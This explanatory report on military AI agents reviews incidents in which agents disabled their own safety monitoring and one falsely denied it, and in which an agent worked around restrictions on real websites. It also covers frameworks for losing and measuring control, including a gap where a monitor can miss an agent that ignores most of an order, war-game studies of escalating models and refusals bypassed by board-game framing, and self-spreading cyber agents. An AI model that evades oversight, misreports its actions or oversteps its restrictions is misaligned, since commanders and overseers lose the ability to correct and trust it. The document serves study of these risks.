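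OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The company then described two more cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

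Anthropic published a similar review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

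These disclosures show that capable agents sometimes treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing a task, as the simulated drone treated its operator's vetoes. A military planner built on the same kind of model would also have a task, written restrictions and access to other programs, so it could fail in the same way. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the disclosures, because the companies chose what to publish and the number of uneventful runs is unknown. The rate for a military planner might also differ because it could have stricter permissions and closer monitoring.

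None of this evidence applies to the image-guided drone. Its recogniser cannot read a restriction, call another program or change its own monitoring, so it meets none of the three conditions for resisting a shutdown. A planner might meet all of them. A planner with permission to edit search areas could also send the drone outside its ten-kilometre square, even if the drone's own software was working correctly.

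### Sahoo's six failures

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists six ways commanders could lose control of military agents. Each comes from an ability that makes agents useful, such as interpreting instructions or revising a plan. The middle column applies the six ways to the river planner.

| Failure | What might happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The planner takes "stop" as permission to destroy bridges the commander needs | Observed in civilian agents |
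| Correction absorption | Told to spare the village, it acknowledges the order but keeps most of the strikes | Conjecture, though civilian agents have worked around restrictions |
| Belief resistance | It keeps listing a farm as a headquarters because its evidence outweighs the officer's word | Conjecture |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small, authorised steps add up to an attack that nobody can call off | Observed as single mistakes, not as a gradual build-up |
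| State divergence | An officer corrects a plan that the planner replaced hours ago | Observed in older automation |
| Cascade severance | Several agents mistake each other's behaviour for signs of tampering and stop accepting corrections | Conjecture |

The ratings are for the general type of failure. Sahoo reports no example of any of the six from a fielded military agent. OpenAI's agents that misread routine instructions are a fairly clear case of interpretive divergence. The best-known irreversible mistakes, such as a company's agent wiping a live database (mentioned in Washington Technology), are more abrupt than the failure Sahoo describes. State divergence resembles the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, when an officer lost track of which mode the batteries were in.

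Sahoo finds no equivalent of cascade severance in traditional automation. That is right if the failure requires agents that form beliefs about each other, but in 2010 trading programs without such beliefs also drove one another into a feedback loop.

Sahoo also proposes a way to measure control while a mission is under way. The measure for corrections is

correction impact ratio = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change

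A ratio of 1 means the order had its full effect, and a ratio near 0 means the agent absorbed it. Five more measures cover the other failures. The software puts all six on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest as the overall score. If the score falls below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.2, they must stop acting on their own and enter a preset safe state.

In a hypothetical scenario, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data, and three become confident that a valuable target is nearby. The commander tells all eight to disregard it, but one makes only 40 per cent of the intended change. The overall score falls to 0.58 and the restrictions take effect.

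The gap between the drones' beliefs and the operator's, which scored 0.58, triggered the restrictions. The disobeyed correction scored higher, at 0.67 (its ratio of 0.4 divided by Sahoo's target of 0.6), but that score calls only for closer monitoring. An agent that ignored most of an order could therefore have kept its freedom of action if its beliefs had looked normal. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating.

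A second safeguard gives each agent a budget for irreversible actions. A database search counts as 0, sending a weapons-release authorisation counts as 1, and the agent has to pause for approval when the budget runs out. With the scenario's budget of 5 per drone, an agent could send five such authorisations before pausing, so a commander would need a separate rule for the most serious actions. The enemy could also exploit the safeguards by faking signs of lost control, which could make an army restrict its own agents at the worst moment. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance".

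### Models in simulated nuclear crises

War games also provide evidence, and they test a planner's judgement more than its obedience. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of simulated countries and found that several tended to escalate. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

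Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer experiment with three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). Each led one of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 described options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

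*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same figure for nuclear threats, which are much less escalatory than nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding something to the opponent. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

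GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. A test without time pressure would have made it look safe. Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other differences between those scenarios may have contributed.

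Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still extreme step, which a random accident then escalated. Payne had programmed these accidents to replace some chosen actions with more violent ones, representing miscommunication or technical failure. A critical LessWrong forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and criticizes the paper for mixing them with the models' choices in its totals. With two players over 329 turns, that is about one accident in every 14 moves. The criticism is fair for the count of nuclear wars, and some of Payne's footnotes describe the accidental outcomes as GPT-5.2's choices. But the accidents do much less to explain why no model ever made a concession.

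Others dispute where the aggression comes from. Panda and Reddie suspect it comes from the training data, because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the rules of the game may be responsible for escalation. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, running each of three versions a few times. When the models set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. Their models also wrote their moves freely, whereas Payne's chose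 from a menu, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the cause. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate the effect of the assigned aim from that of the move format.

If they are right about goals, that is only partly reassuring, because a military planner normally has a goal. An order to stop the enemy at the river is closer to their third version than to the first two.

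Whether a model refuses can also depend on how the question is worded. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test of nine models in which one side has nuclear weapons and launching them is always the winning move. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in a board game. Refusal is therefore a weak safeguard in a planning system, where the choice may appear as one line in a list of options.

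Testers can use these games to find out whether a model's advice changes with a deadline, a goal or a choice of words, and then look for the same changes in a military planner. The games cannot measure how often such a planner would recommend a nuclear strike. Claude never chose full-scale nuclear war in the 14 times it played a national leader, counting both sides of its game against itself. Even if those were independent trials, that record would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent.

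Repeating a game thousands of times would narrow the range, but only for that game. In another set of games, League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier, which suggests that the models were sometimes reciting history. Real planners also advise people who can reject the advice. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already shape what human strategists discuss.

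### Agents that attack computer networks

Dubber and Lazar think that military cyber agents are a likelier route to catastrophe than armed robots, mainly because software can copy itself and needs no ammunition. Suppose that 100 copies of an agent are loose on the internet, each makes 0.2 new copies a day, and defenders then remove a fifth of the total. The number is multiplied each day by

1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

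and falls to about 29 after 30 days. If defenders find only a tenth, the daily factor is 1.08 and the 100 copies become about 1,000. Removing most of them would not end the problem, because the survivors could start again.

An agent could also spread itself across many machines and store spare parts of itself, so that it could repair the damage when defenders shut some of the machines down. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to aim such agents at electricity, water and fuel supplies, because threatening to disrupt them gives leverage over an enemy. A small state might build a digital version of the Dead Hand, the Soviet system designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike if the country's leaders were killed.

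When Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025, no fully autonomous military cyber agent was publicly known. AI tools could help with nearly every stage of an attack, but were weakest at choosing actions without human direction once inside a network. Dubber and Lazar argued that the remaining problem was how to combine existing tools, and that it would be solved long before anyone built a superintelligence.

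They answer three objections. The first is that agents are too fragile. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that two simple self-spreading programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without adapting. The second is that defenders would notice such large programs. They reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected in time. The third is that a ban would work, which they doubt because states can build cyber weapons cheaply and deny having them.

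The second reply is the weakest, because stealing a large file once is easier to hide than running a large model for months, which takes powerful processors and a lot of electricity. Dubber and Lazar accept that slow connections would also hamper a model spread over many machines, though they expect engineers to overcome this. The 2017 attacks are a better precedent for great economic damage than for mass death, which would probably require essential services to stay down for a long time.

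The missing stage now looks much less difficult than it did in 2025. Kempkey and colleagues, citing the Congressional Research Service, write that agents can now find vulnerabilities and carry out intrusions with minimal human intervention. The laboratory incidents of 2026 add evidence that agents can get into outside organisations without anyone intending them to.

Armed forces are also building their own agents. In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command set up a task force that trains agents in an isolated test network and then lets them work on the Army's real network. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that none "have strayed to this point". According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the command uses the agents for both attack and defence, and a person is currently in the loop for all their work. Eubank plans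 to loosen the restrictions as the agents prove reliable.

His statement is evidence about a supervised programme that was a few months old. He gave no figures and did not say what he meant by straying. No military agent is publicly known to have escaped and kept spreading, so the central step in Dubber and Lazar's argument remains a forecast.

Defenders can also use AI agents. The Army's Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that detect malicious activity on its networks and respond without human help. In the example above, the number of copies starts to fall if defenders remove a fifth of them each day instead of a tenth. But an army's defences do little to protect a small town's water company, and a defensive agent needs wide access to the network it protects, so an agent that failed would already have that access. Dubber and Lazar therefore also recommend manual controls and paper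 records, which keep working no matter how many copies survive.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that make general-purpose models can restrict how customers use them, so these companies have a say in military use that the maker of a missile seeker rarely has. Anthropic's contract barred using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. As Nguyen and Horowitz recount, the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

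Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The government instead argues that commanders do not fully control their own equipment if a supplier can alter or restrict a model that soldiers depend on. The June memorandum adopts this view and requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use.

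The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, issued under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

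A supplier's limits can stop a use that its engineers know to be unreliable, but a private company is an odd body to decide how a country fights. Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits. Whoever sets them, a rule against autonomous weapons would not clearly cover the river planner, because a commander approves its plan and the drones that carry it out do not contain the model.

### Whether smaller wars make poor control more likely

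Most research on AI and war concerns conflict between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether other wars, including civil wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state, make loss of control over advanced AI more likely or more harmful. They suggest three ways this could happen. An army under pressure may deploy a system before anyone has made it safe. A government short of officials may give AI more access and authority. If something goes wrong in a war zone, outsiders may not see it, may be unable to tell that AI caused it, or may have no safe way to get in and stop it.

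Kempkey and colleagues give a counterargument to each. Armies may avoid unpredictable systems when failure would do the most harm. AI might strengthen a weak administration by improving its records and helping its officials coordinate. Satellite images and public data make war zones easier to observe than they used to be. They call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not estimate the size of the effect.

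The war in Ukraine partly supports the first mechanism. Jamming has given both armies a reason to let drones attack without human approval, which shows that war can weaken human supervision. But these drones are narrow systems that do roughly what their makers intended, so they are not evidence that war leads armies to field general-purpose agents with aims of their own.

All three mechanisms also depend on smaller states or armed groups obtaining highly capable models. They could get them through open-weight releases, which let anyone download a model's parameters and run it on their own computers. The supplier could then not enforce limits on how the model is used or withdraw it after an accident.
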